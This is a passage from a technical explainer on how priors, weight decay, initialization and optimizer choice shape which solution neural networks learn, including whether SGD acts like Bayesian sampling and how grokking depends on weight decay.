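| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 1 | 1.72 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 0 and 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 5 and −4 | 9 | 20.50 | 9 | 8.17 |

With L = 1, the even split has the smallest penalty, and the model predicts 0 on (1, −1). With L = 2, all splits without negative values have the same penalty, so the prediction can be anything between −β and β. With L = 3, the solutions with the smallest penalty put all the weight on one input and predict β or −β. Weight decay doesn't determine which input, so that depends on the starting weights or other details of training.

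Longer chains also make the outcome more sensitive to small differences in the prior. Suppose the decay on the second chain is 10% stronger. With L = 1, the split shifts only to 0.524β and 0.476β, and the prediction rises from 0 to 0.048β. With L = 2, the solution with the smallest penalty uses only x₁, and the prediction becomes β. The same is true for L = 3, but the solution that uses only x₂ remains a local minimum, so gradient descent could still reach it.

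These results depend on the separate chains. In a fully connected linear network, every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer. *Implicit bias of SGD in L₂-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) gives the smallest sum of squared weights with which such a network can represent a linear map. It is L times the sum of the map's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. Singular values measure how strongly a linear map stretches its inputs along different directions. A map from two inputs to one output has only one nonzero singular value, √(w₁² + w₂²), where w₁ and w₂ are the overall weights on the inputs. The even split minimizes this value at every depth, so a fully connected network with three layers predicts 0, whereas the separate chains with L = 3 predict β or −β. Both models can compute the same set of functions, have the same depth and are trained on the same data with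 the same weight decay. Dai, Karzand and Srebro, in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, examine such differences for other connection patterns, including convolutional and residual networks.

With several outputs, depth matters in fully connected networks too. The exponent 2/L then favours maps with few nonzero singular values, which respond to only a few directions in the input. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (2023) finds that adding linear layers to a ReLU network creates a similar preference for functions that vary along only a few input directions. Such a network would tend to ignore changes in the remaining directions, which is useful if they contain noise but harmful if they contain the feature that matters on new inputs.

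Nobody has a formula for deep ReLU networks in general that is as simple as the one for chains. But Ongie and Parhi prove that with more than two layers, and at least two inputs and two outputs, the average of two functions can have a higher penalty than either function. The same happens in the chains with L = 3, where the penalty is 1.5 for using either input alone and 1.89 for the average of the two solutions. Such a penalty can favour a single solution over a compromise, even though the corresponding prior on the weights is an ordinary Gaussian.

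All of this concerns the peak of the posterior. If both chains have the same prior, the full posterior treats x₁ and x₂ symmetrically, so its average prediction on (1, −1) is 0 for every L, and only the spread around that average changes. The number of weights in a chain therefore affects the prediction from training a single network, but not the prediction from averaging over the posterior.

### Measuring the prior over functions

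A function's representation cost depends only on the lowest-penalty weights that compute it. Another approach is to draw all the weights at random from the prior and record which function the network computes. The probability of a function is then the prior mass of all the weight settings that compute it.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) sampled random weights for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, almost all of which the network can compute. If they were equally probable, even ten billion random draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice, but some functions appeared repeatedly. The frequencies fitted a curve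 on which the most common function has a probability of about 1% and the function of rank r is 1/r times as probable. Over all possible functions, the curve's probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although the samples could cover only about ten.

The frequent functions were simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could considerably shorten the list of each function's 128 outputs. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference.

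All classifiers that label every training example correctly have the same likelihood, so the prior alone determines their relative posterior probabilities. With 64 of the 128 inputs in the training set, about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit perfectly.

### What happened when researchers changed it

A correlation between simple functions and good predictions doesn't show that the prior is responsible, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues altered the prior in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023). They replaced ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off for large inputs, in a ten-layer network. They then raised the scale of the random weights from 1 to 8, which weakened the bias toward simple functions.

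The researchers trained these networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks with scale 8 made far more errors than those with scale 1. The scale 8 networks typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the scale 1 networks typically learned simpler ones. For very complex targets, both did badly. Choosing at random among all functions that fit the training data was no better than guessing, whatever the target.

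Even at scale 8, the prior favours each simple function over a typical complex one. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. But the average probability is only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions has a probability of roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and a hundred million random draws would almost certainly miss it. The number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. At scale 1, the probability of an individual function roughly halves with each bit, so random draws vary widely in complexity. At scale 8, it falls more slowly, so nearly all draws are complex.

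Larger image datasets gave similar results. With 1,000 training images from MNIST or 5,000 from CIFAR-10, the test error of tanh networks increased with both the weight scale and the number of layers. But the weight scale also determined the starting weights, so part of the higher error could come from the path that gradient descent took. The evidence that the prior is the cause is stronger for the yes-or-no functions. Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the learned functions from the prior and the training data alone, and the predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks.

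### Whether simplicity comes from the architecture

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a general theorem about compressible outputs to argue that many kinds of deep network should favour simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) dispute that this preference is inherent to neural networks. They also sampled random weights, but varied the network's components and measured complexity in three ways, including how rapidly the output changes with the input.

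ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight scale tested. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions (the function each neuron applies to its weighted sum), complexity rose sharply with depth and with larger weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low. Layer normalization, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard size, removed the influence of the weight scale. Making a layer wider had no effect. The researchers also built a sine-wave network that gives all frequencies equal weight. With random weights, it produced something like white noise, and it was useless for learning in practice.

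The disagreement is partly about what counts as a preference for simplicity. Teney and colleagues measured how complex a typical random network is, whereas Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the probabilities of individual functions. In the tanh networks with scale 8, an individual simple function is more probable than an individual complex one, but complex functions are so much more numerous that a typical random network is not simple.

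Doubling every weight in a three-layer ReLU network with no biases multiplies its output by eight but doesn't change the output's sign or the function's shape. In a tanh network, larger weights push neurons towards the flat ends of the tanh curve, and the output can then change abruptly between nearby inputs. A wider Gaussian prior therefore favours more complex functions in a tanh network but has almost no effect on the shape of functions in such a ReLU network, although it still changes the strength of the penalty relative to the loss.

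### When the simpler function is a shortcut

A preference for simple functions helps when the intended function is simple, but it can do harm when a simpler one also fits the training data. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits next to a coloured band. The labels were proportional both to the digit and to the intensity of the colour, so a network could fit the training data using either. They then tested the networks on two sets of images, each with only one cue intact, to see which cue each network had learned.

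The researchers multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant, which imitates changing the scale of the weights. With tanh, sine and Gaussian activations, small constants led the networks to rely on the colour. Accuracy on the digits peaked at an intermediate constant and fell at larger ones. If the intended task is to read the digits, a stronger preference for simplicity therefore makes the shortcut more likely, and weakening that preference helps only up to a point. The experiment suggests that a narrow prior on the weights of such networks could favour the colour, although it did not vary weight decay itself.

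Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an algorithm to design activation functions. Each training image combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and both indicated the correct label. A fully connected ReLU network relied entirely on the digit. On images where only the photograph indicated the label, its accuracy was 10%, which is chance for ten classes. The researchers then optimized one activation function for recognizing the digit and another for recognizing the photograph. When they trained networks with either function on the same combined images, the networks relied more on the part that function was optimized to recognize.

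To find these functions, however, the algorithm needed validation images in which only one part was informative. The information about which solution to prefer therefore came from outside the ambiguous training data, as it did when an engineer knew in advance that x₂ was irrelevant. Even then, accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous photographs, and networks trained for long enough went back to relying mainly on the digits.

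## Whether gradient descent finds the solution the posterior favours

Gradient descent does not compute a posterior. Results about priors therefore apply to trained networks only if training ends where most of the posterior's mass lies or, when the loss includes a penalty, at the posterior's peak.

We can compare gradient descent with the posterior exactly in the two-input model, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training. Each training example changes both weights by the same amount, so gradient descent moves their sum to β and never changes their difference. Suppose an engineer draws the starting weights independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and uses no penalty. The trained model's prediction on (1, −1) is then the starting difference between the weights, which has mean 0 and variance 2. The posterior prediction has the same mean and variance if the prior is that same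 Gaussian. Each training run therefore amounts to one draw from the posterior, with the distribution of starting weights acting as the prior.

The two distributions no longer match if the prior variances of w₁ and w₂ are 9 and 1. Gradient descent still preserves the starting difference, so its prediction has mean 0 and variance 10, while the posterior's has mean 0.8β and variance 3.6. Gradient descent goes to the solution nearest its starting point, and that distance counts changes in w₁ and w₂ equally, although the prior lets w₁ vary more. If the engineer makes the steps for w₁ nine times as large as those for w₂, the distributions match again. The implied prior therefore depends on the update rule as well as the starting weights.

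### A million trained networks

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for real networks in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, computes each step from a small random batch of training examples. The researchers trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even from odd digits in 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated this a million times from new random weights, stopping each run after the first pass through the data with no training errors. They then recorded each network's labels for 100 test images and counted two networks as the same function if all 100 labels matched. About 10³⁰ such functions are possible.

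They drew a million posterior samples from a Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network with random weights. The two methods found 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each distribution, and their frequencies under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Results were broadly similar for fashion images, film reviews and radar measurements of the ionosphere, and for several other optimizers.

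This agreement is more informative than similar error rates would be, because methods with similar error rates can find different functions. An idealized form of gradient descent, with an infinitely wide network and infinitely small steps, had an average error of 1.69%, close to the other two, but it missed functions that SGD found in about a third of its runs.

The number of matching functions still overstates the evidence somewhat. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so they could predict a function's frequency from the error rate on each image. Matching the frequencies of 913 functions may therefore require little more than matching 100 error rates, most of them close to zero.

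The test images in the MNIST comparison also came from the same distribution as the training images, so the comparison could not detect disagreements that appear only off-distribution. In the two-input model with variances of 9 and 1, for example, gradient descent and the posterior agree on every input with x₁ = x₂ but disagree on (1, −1). The MNIST comparison supports using priors to predict accuracy on the training distribution, but it leaves open whether they also predict behaviour off-distribution.

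### Noise near a single solution

Another argument for treating SGD as Bayesian relies on its noise. With a constant step size, SGD never settles, because each batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) calculated the distribution of the weights as they bounce around a minimum, and asked which step size makes that distribution most like the posterior.

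Take a single weight whose average loss rises as hw²/2, and let c be the variance of the gradient across examples. With step size η, batch size B and n training examples, the two variances are

SGD: ηc/(2hB)  posterior: 1/(nh)

For a single weight, the variance of SGD equals the posterior variance when the step size η is 2B/(nc), where B is the batch size, n is the number of training examples and c is the gradient variance. For B = 32, n = 10,000 and c = 1, this gives a step size of 0.0064. With many weights, a single step size can't match the posterior variance in every direction. If the gradient variance is 1 in one direction and 4 in another, the best compromise gives SGD 40% of the posterior variance in the first and 160% in the second. Mandt and colleagues prove that rescaling the steps by the inverse of the noise covariance removes the mismatch. They also show that momentum, which carries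 part of each step into the next, changes only the size of the distribution. Step size, batch size and momentum therefore together set one noise level. This fits an observation by Mingard and colleagues that changing the batch size altered how often each function was learned, and that changing the step size could compensate for it.

The derivation assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction from the minimum and that the weights stay near it, so it doesn't apply to a connected set of solutions. In the two-input model, no batch pushes the weights along the line of solutions, so the noise in that direction is zero. If the engineer adds weight decay, SGD moves steadily to the even split and stays there, while the posterior still has a variance of 2 for the prediction on (1, −1). Mandt and colleagues recognize that missing noise is a problem and suggest adding a little artificial noise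 in all directions.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that if the noise in SGD were equally strong everywhere, SGD would behave like a standard method for sampling a posterior. At the right noise level, the chance of finding the weights near a given minimum would be proportional to the evidence for it, which is exp(−F) for a region with free energy F. But the method needs enough time to move between minima, and Mandt and colleagues note that the time to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it.

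### A transition that training did not make

Chen and colleagues also trained their six-feature network, whose posterior switches from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. To see whether training makes the same switch, they ran SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a square that represents only four features. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior for 100 examples.

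The runs resembled the posterior in one respect. As training went on, simple, poorly fitting solutions gave way to complex, better-fitting ones, much as they do in the posterior as the amount of data grows. The loss stayed level for long periods at values that matched known polygon solutions, then dropped suddenly, and the estimated λ rose with each drop.

However, Chen and colleagues never observed the switch from pentagon to hexagon during training. The runs that started from the square lasted about 225,000 steps each. One common sequence ended at a modified pentagon, which outputs a small constant for the sixth feature whatever the input. This solution has the same λ as the hexagon, 8.5, but a higher loss, 0.0618 compared with 0.0482. Ignoring constant terms, the free energy formula therefore favours the hexagon at every dataset size. They suggest that the switch may be possible but very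 improbable at any one step, or that a high barrier separates the two regions.

They conclude that a switch in the posterior need not have a counterpart in training. They hypothesize that every switch seen in training does have a counterpart in the posterior, and their analysis supports this for all but two of the observed switches, where it was inconclusive. If the hypothesis holds more widely, researchers can use the posterior to predict which changes could occur during training, but not which of them will occur before training ends. Whether a switch occurs affects the network's ordinary outputs, since a network that stays at the pentagon can't reconstruct the sixth feature.

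### Starting weights as a hidden regularizer

When gradient descent does reach the solution set, the size of the starting weights can determine where on it the weights end up. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, derived an exact formula for a linear model in which each overall weight is a difference of two squares, wᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ². All the a's and b's start at the same value s, so the overall weights start at zero. The researchers proved that if gradient descent with very small steps and no penalty fits the data perfectly, it finds the solution that minimizes

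Q(w) = s² · Σ q(wᵢ/s²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, so a large s makes Q proportional to the sum of the squared overall weights, as with a Gaussian prior on them. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|, and as s approaches zero, minimizing Q becomes equivalent to minimizing the sum of the weights' absolute values, as with a Laplace prior.

To see the effect, suppose that x₂ is always twice x₁ in training and that y equals x₁. The solutions are then all the weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. The formula gives:

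| Starting value s | Final w₁ and w₂ | Prediction on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.199 and 0.400 | 0.199 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 and 0.467 | 0.067 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 and 0.496 | 0.007 |

All three models fit the training data perfectly. With small starting values, the model relies almost entirely on x₂, so the choice of starting values changes its output on inputs that break the training pattern.

It can also affect ordinary accuracy. If only 5 of 1,000 inputs matter, the small-start solution needs a number of examples proportional to 5 × log 1,000, or about 35, while the large-start solution needs a number proportional to 1,000. However, very small starting values slow training because the gradient vanishes when all weights are zero. Woodworth and colleagues show that the two-factor model can need an exponentially small s to get close to the absolute-value limit, whereas models with three or more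 factors get close at much larger values of s.

The hidden regularizer differs from weight decay on the factors. With three factors per weight, weight decay corresponds to a penalty on |w|^(2/3), but gradient descent from small initial values, without weight decay, still favours the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the equal-inputs example, such weight decay favours using a single input, whereas the model of Woodworth and colleagues, trained without a penalty, splits the weight evenly when all factors start at the same value.

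The relative size of the layers at initialization also affects which solution gradient descent finds. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) study a network with one hidden neuron, whose output is a(w·x). If both layers have the same step size and there is no penalty, gradient descent with tiny steps preserves a² − ‖w‖². Any initial imbalance therefore persists, whereas a Gaussian prior would favour layers of equal norm. The researchers also trained wider ReLU networks on the outputs of a smaller one, varying the initial imbalance and overall scale. Networks with small overall scale and larger output weights learned useful features fastest and had the lowest test loss. When the input weights were larger, the hidden neurons did not align with those of the smaller network.

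The scale of the starting parameters doesn't always affect which solution training finds. In *Untrainable elements determine what physical learning remembers*, Dangol (2026) simulated circuits of adjustable resistors that learn to produce target voltages. If every resistor is trainable, multiplying all the starting conductances by the same factor provably has no effect on the learned function. When four elements were fixed, the same change altered the outputs by a median of 8% or 12%, depending on the type of element. In the fully trainable circuits, changing the relative sizes of the starting conductances changed the learned function by about 16%, while switching between three update rules typically changed it by 0.1% or less.

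### What each optimizer minimizes

In other models the update rule has a large effect. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows which solution various optimizers reach in linear models without a penalty. For squared error, gradient descent finds the solution closest to its starting weights in Euclidean distance. Step size and batch size don't change that solution as long as training converges, and neither does momentum if the weights start at zero.

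Mirror descent, a generalization of gradient descent, replaces ordinary distance with a measure that the engineer chooses. One version multiplies each weight by a factor at every step instead of adding to it. In the example with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, the end points are:

| Update | Start | Final w₁ and w₂ | Prediction on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | (0, 0) | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Additive | (1, 1) | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.6 |
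| Multiplicative | (1, 1) | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.5 |

Gunasekar and colleagues found no such simple rule for other optimizers. The solution can depend on the step size for natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step to the local geometry of the model, and for steepest descent, which moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest relative to a chosen norm.

In classification with cross-entropy loss, if a linear model can separate the classes, there is no finite solution because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. With small enough steps, however, steepest descent converges in direction to the weights that maximize the margin among all weights of norm 1. The margin is the smallest score of any training example in favour of its correct class. The starting weights no longer affect the limiting direction, but the choice of norm does. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 2) in the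 positive class and (−1, −2) in the negative one. Gradient descent uses the ordinary norm and converges to the direction (1, 2), which puts the new input (3, −1) in the positive class. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, converges to the direction (0, 1), which puts the same input in the negative class.

The limit can be too far off to matter in practice. In a classification version of the two-input model, gradient descent preserves w₁ − w₂ while the sum grows. If the starting difference is −1, the score on (1, −0.9) becomes positive only when the sum exceeds 19. By then the loss on a training example with inputs (1, 1) is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, and most engineers would have stopped training long before. On (1, −1), the score equals w₁ − w₂, so the starting difference determines the class however long training runs.

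AdaGrad gives each weight its own step size based on that weight's past gradients. The solution it reaches depends on the initial weights and the initial step size, even in the limit.

### Optimizers in larger networks

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should design optimizers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. As an illustration, they trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels rearranged differently. The network trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for interactions between weights, forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW. Its hidden activity also occupied fewer dimensions, which they had predicted would reduce interference between tasks.

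In their second experiment, a network learned the ten digits two at a time. Adam again caused more forgetting than Shampoo, and a smaller step size did not reduce it. But this time the Adam network had the more similar features for different digits, which complicates the explanation for the difference in forgetting. In both experiments, the choice of optimizer affected the outputs on earlier tasks after further training. The results don't show that networks with the same outputs on one task would also differ on unfamiliar inputs.

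Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, describe a mostly internal difference between networks trained to add numbers modulo 31. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. With Adam and an ordinary weight penalty, the computation was concentrated in about 154 neurons of the first hidden layer, judging by the size of their outgoing weights. When the researchers rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in that layer received an equally strong learning signal, the number rose to about 254. Both networks represented the numbers as angles and added the angles.

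The outputs differed slightly, as test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, or from one error to about nine on the roughly 384 held-out sums. In networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, however, both versions reached 99.8%, although one used about 332 neurons and the other used nearly all of them, so at that width they differed almost entirely in their internal arrangement.

The arrangement still affected what happened when the researchers changed the network:

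| | Concentrated (154 neurons) | Distributed (254 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons removable, smallest first, at 90% accuracy | 62% | 20% |
| Targeted deletions until accuracy fell below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Training passes to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 |

A new network needed 1,410 passes to learn subtraction. After the researchers removed the concentrated network's nearly unused neurons, that network needed about 1,200 passes, so much of its advantage had come from those neurons.

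How widely the computation spread across neurons depended on the balance between the learning signal and weight decay. When a neuron's signal is too weak to offset the decay, its weights shrink toward zero. When Sager and colleagues left the gradients alone and scaled each neuron's weight decay to its signal, the computation spread out as much as it did with equalized signals. When they equalized the gradients but kept each neuron's original ratio of signal to decay, the computation stayed concentrated. The learning rule therefore selects a solution largely by altering the regularizer, since equalizing the signal is much like giving each neuron its own decay coefficient, or its own prior variance, that changes during training.

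Other update rules in the same study did change the outputs. Sign-SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient, fitted the training sums but got almost all the held-out sums wrong, even after 15,000 passes.

### When a penalty overrides these choices

The starting weights, optimizer, step size and stopping time can all act like a prior, in that they select among solutions that fit the data equally well. The starting weights do so most directly, as in the two-input model.

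Weight decay slowly removes the influence of the starting weights. Along a flat direction, each step multiplies what remains of the starting value by 1 − 2γη. With a penalty coefficient γ of 0.0005 and a step size η of 0.1, 37% is left after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 50,000. The two-input model therefore needs a long run to reach the even split that the penalty favours, and much of the random starting difference remains after a short one. The penalty also evens out the layers in the one-neuron network of Kunin and colleagues, where the imbalance shrinks twice as fast.

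Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to penalizing a weight's distance from its starting value. For a weight that starts at zero and whose loss has curvature h, T steps with learning rate η cover a fraction 1 − exp(−hηT) of the way to the best value. With a penalty of strength γ, the weight settles at a fraction h/(h + 2γ) of the best value. If ηT is 10, the matching γ is about 0.05, and a weight in a direction with curvature 0.01 gets 9.5% of the way with early stopping and 9.1% with the penalty. If the weight doesn't start at zero but the penalty still pulls it towards zero, the two methods differ in a completely flat direction, where early stopping leaves the weight at its starting value and the penalty moves it to zero.

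The solution also depends on how the optimizer applies the penalty. If the loss plus penalty has a single minimum, every optimizer that converges to it finds the same solution, and the step size affects only how long this takes and the noise around the minimum. AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step, outside the rescaled gradient, rather than adding the penalty to the loss. It generally doesn't converge to the minimum of the loss plus γ‖w‖², so the corresponding Gaussian prior doesn't describe which solution it selects.

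If the penalized loss has several minima, as it does for the three-factor chains, the one that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. Even if the solution that uses only x₁ has the lower penalty, a network that starts close enough to the solution that uses only x₂ will end there.

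## Weight decay and the switch from memorizing to generalizing

Some networks fit their training set early but generalize to new examples only after much more training, a pattern called grokking. The training loss is close to zero both before and after they start to generalize, so training has moved them from one solution to another that fits the same data.

The standard task is addition modulo a prime number, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 60 + 50 is 13. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a small network on 1,882 of the 9,409 (97²) possible pairs of numbers. After 1,000 steps it answered every training pair correctly, but for thousands of steps after that it got only about a fifth of the other pairs right. It reached 99% on those other pairs at step 33,000.

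A network can memorize the answer to each training pair separately, or it can learn a general method. The networks of Sager and colleagues learned to add the numbers as angles, with a full turn standing for p, so sums above p wrap around. Neel Nanda and colleagues found this method by reverse-engineering a trained Transformer. Memorization and the general method both give the right answer on every training pair, but they differ on held-out pairs from the same source.

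### Why a weight penalty can favour the general method

Ziming Liu and colleagues linked grokking to weight size. In their account, a network with large starting weights memorizes quickly, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights to a size at which the network generalizes. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason for the link between smaller weights and generalization.

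A network gives each possible answer a score. Once it gets every training answer right, larger scores still lower the cross-entropy loss, but they require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Varma and colleagues call the part of a network that carries out one method a circuit, and call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with a small weight norm. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one, gradient descent can lower the sum of the loss and the penalty by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

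They illustrate this with a toy model. On a training pair, the generalizing circuit adds g to the correct answer's score and the memorizing circuit adds m. On a new pair, the memorizing circuit adds m to a wrong answer's score instead, so the network is right only if g is larger than m. In a network with κ layers, the squared norm a circuit needs grows as its score to the power 2/κ, as it did for the chains of weights in an earlier section. Suppose memorizing takes twice the squared norm for the same score. With κ = 1, the squared norm needed to reach a given total score is smallest when two thirds of that score comes from the generalizing circuit. With κ = 2, it is smallest when the whole score comes from the generalizing circuit. The same is true with κ = 3, but pure memorizing is then also a local minimum.

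Efficiency alone doesn't produce a delay. When Varma and colleagues let both circuits learn at the same speed, the toy model generalized immediately. When they made the generalizing circuit slower, it showed grokking. When they made it slower and less efficient, it never generalized.

### A critical dataset size

Each additional training pair gives the memorizing circuit another answer to store, so it needs more norm to keep its scores high. The general method already covers the new pair. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size above which generalizing needs less norm than memorizing. Because weight decay penalizes norm, adding data can select the general method even though both solutions fit all the data.

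The strength of weight decay should not affect the critical size, since it multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. Likewise, every γ above zero led to the same even split in the two-input model.

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on one-layer Transformers that learned addition modulo 113. To measure how large a norm memorizing requires, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorized. The norm needed for a given score rose with the number of examples in these networks, but not in networks that had learned the general method. However, efficiency varied a lot between random starts, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the generalizing ones.

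In another test, they trained networks on all pairs until the networks generalized, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell sharply to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The drop came at the same size for every strength of weight decay they tried, and they found similar results on nine other tasks. This is strong evidence for the efficiency account, because the networks lost the general method even though it still fit the remaining pairs perfectly.

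Near the critical training set size, the memorizing and generalizing circuits should be about equally strong. Of 200 runs trained on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six ended with intermediate test accuracy, such as 83%.

### Changing the strength of weight decay

If weight decay drives the switch, stronger decay should make it happen sooner. Manir and Rupa trained a four-layer network at different weight decay settings, with three runs per setting and at most 400,000 steps per run. Training software usually penalizes half the squared norm, so the weight decay setting corresponds to 2γ. The last column multiplies this setting by the average delay between fitting the training pairs and generalizing.

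| Weight decay setting | Runs that generalized | Average delay in steps | Setting × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,000 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,000 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Manir and Rupa conclude that both too little and too much weight decay prevent generalization. But the product in the last column is almost constant, so a network with a setting of 0.00001 should take about two million steps to generalize. Those runs may have ended too early. At 0.002, by contrast, the penalty was so strong that the network could not even fit the training pairs.

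Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. Among the networks that generalized, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives this relationship for linear models, where weight decay makes the weights shrink exponentially along flat directions. Exponential shrinking also fits the finding in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) that the delay grew with the logarithm of the ratio between the memorizing and generalizing norms.

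Manir and Rupa also recorded the size of the weights at the moment of generalization. In five networks of equal width, the typical weight was between 0.016 and 0.025, although one network took 15 times as long as another to generalize. This fits Liu and colleagues' idea that generalization begins at a certain norm. But all five runs used weight decay, so the weights were shrinking anyway. To test whether the small norm causes generalization, researchers need networks that generalize without a small norm.

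### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks generalize without weight decay. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports on a network with 12,000 parameters trained on addition modulo 10. It generalized in about 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% with weight decay of 0.1, and none with weight decay of 1.0. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), a two-layer network trained on 80% of all input pairs reached perfect test accuracy without a penalty on its weights.

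With fewer training pairs, networks without weight decay often stay at the memorizing solution. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced this to rounding errors. After a network has fitted all its training pairs, it lowers the loss mainly by scaling up its scores. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. When the correct answer's score is far enough ahead of the others, the computed loss is therefore exactly zero, and the learning signal for that answer disappears.

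To turn a network's scores into probabilities, Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual exponential with a function that grows more slowly. A network trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 113, which had stayed at chance with the exponential, then generalized without any penalty, even though its weight norm rose substantially. A falling norm is therefore not necessary for grokking. In these experiments, weight decay may have seemed essential partly because it kept the scores small enough for learning to continue.

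Weight decay may still help a network keep the general method. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without weight decay generalized but later stopped generalizing, while the same network trained with a weight decay of 0.01 remained stable.

The solution with the smallest norm doesn't always generalize, either. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) describes a problem where it only memorizes. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) prove that a model can show grokking without weight decay. Each input to their model has one core feature, whose sign always gives the correct label but whose size ε is small, and many noise features unrelated to the label. The model multiplies the core feature by a product of two weights, uv, and gives each noise feature an ordinary weight. It quickly fits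 most of the training labels using the noise, while uv grows slowly.

Weight decay can prevent the model from generalizing. The smallest penalty for getting an output of θ from the core feature is (c/ε)|θ|, where c is the weight decay setting, so the penalty is larger when the feature is weaker (smaller ε). With 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, a setting of 0.001 drives the core feature's contribution to zero, and the model never generalizes. With ε = 0.1 instead, the contribution settles at about 90% of its ideal value, and test accuracy passes 95%.

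### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose a rival explanation for the delay that doesn't require a penalty. In their account, the network at first behaves like a linear model that combines fixed, random features. In this "lazy" phase, it fits the training data with features poorly suited to the task. Later the features change, and the network finds a solution that generalizes. The delay requires a dataset large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but small enough that it can first fit the data without generalizing.

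Experiments support this. According to *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025), methods that move a network out of the lazy phase from the start, such as smaller starting weights, also remove the delay between memorizing and generalizing.

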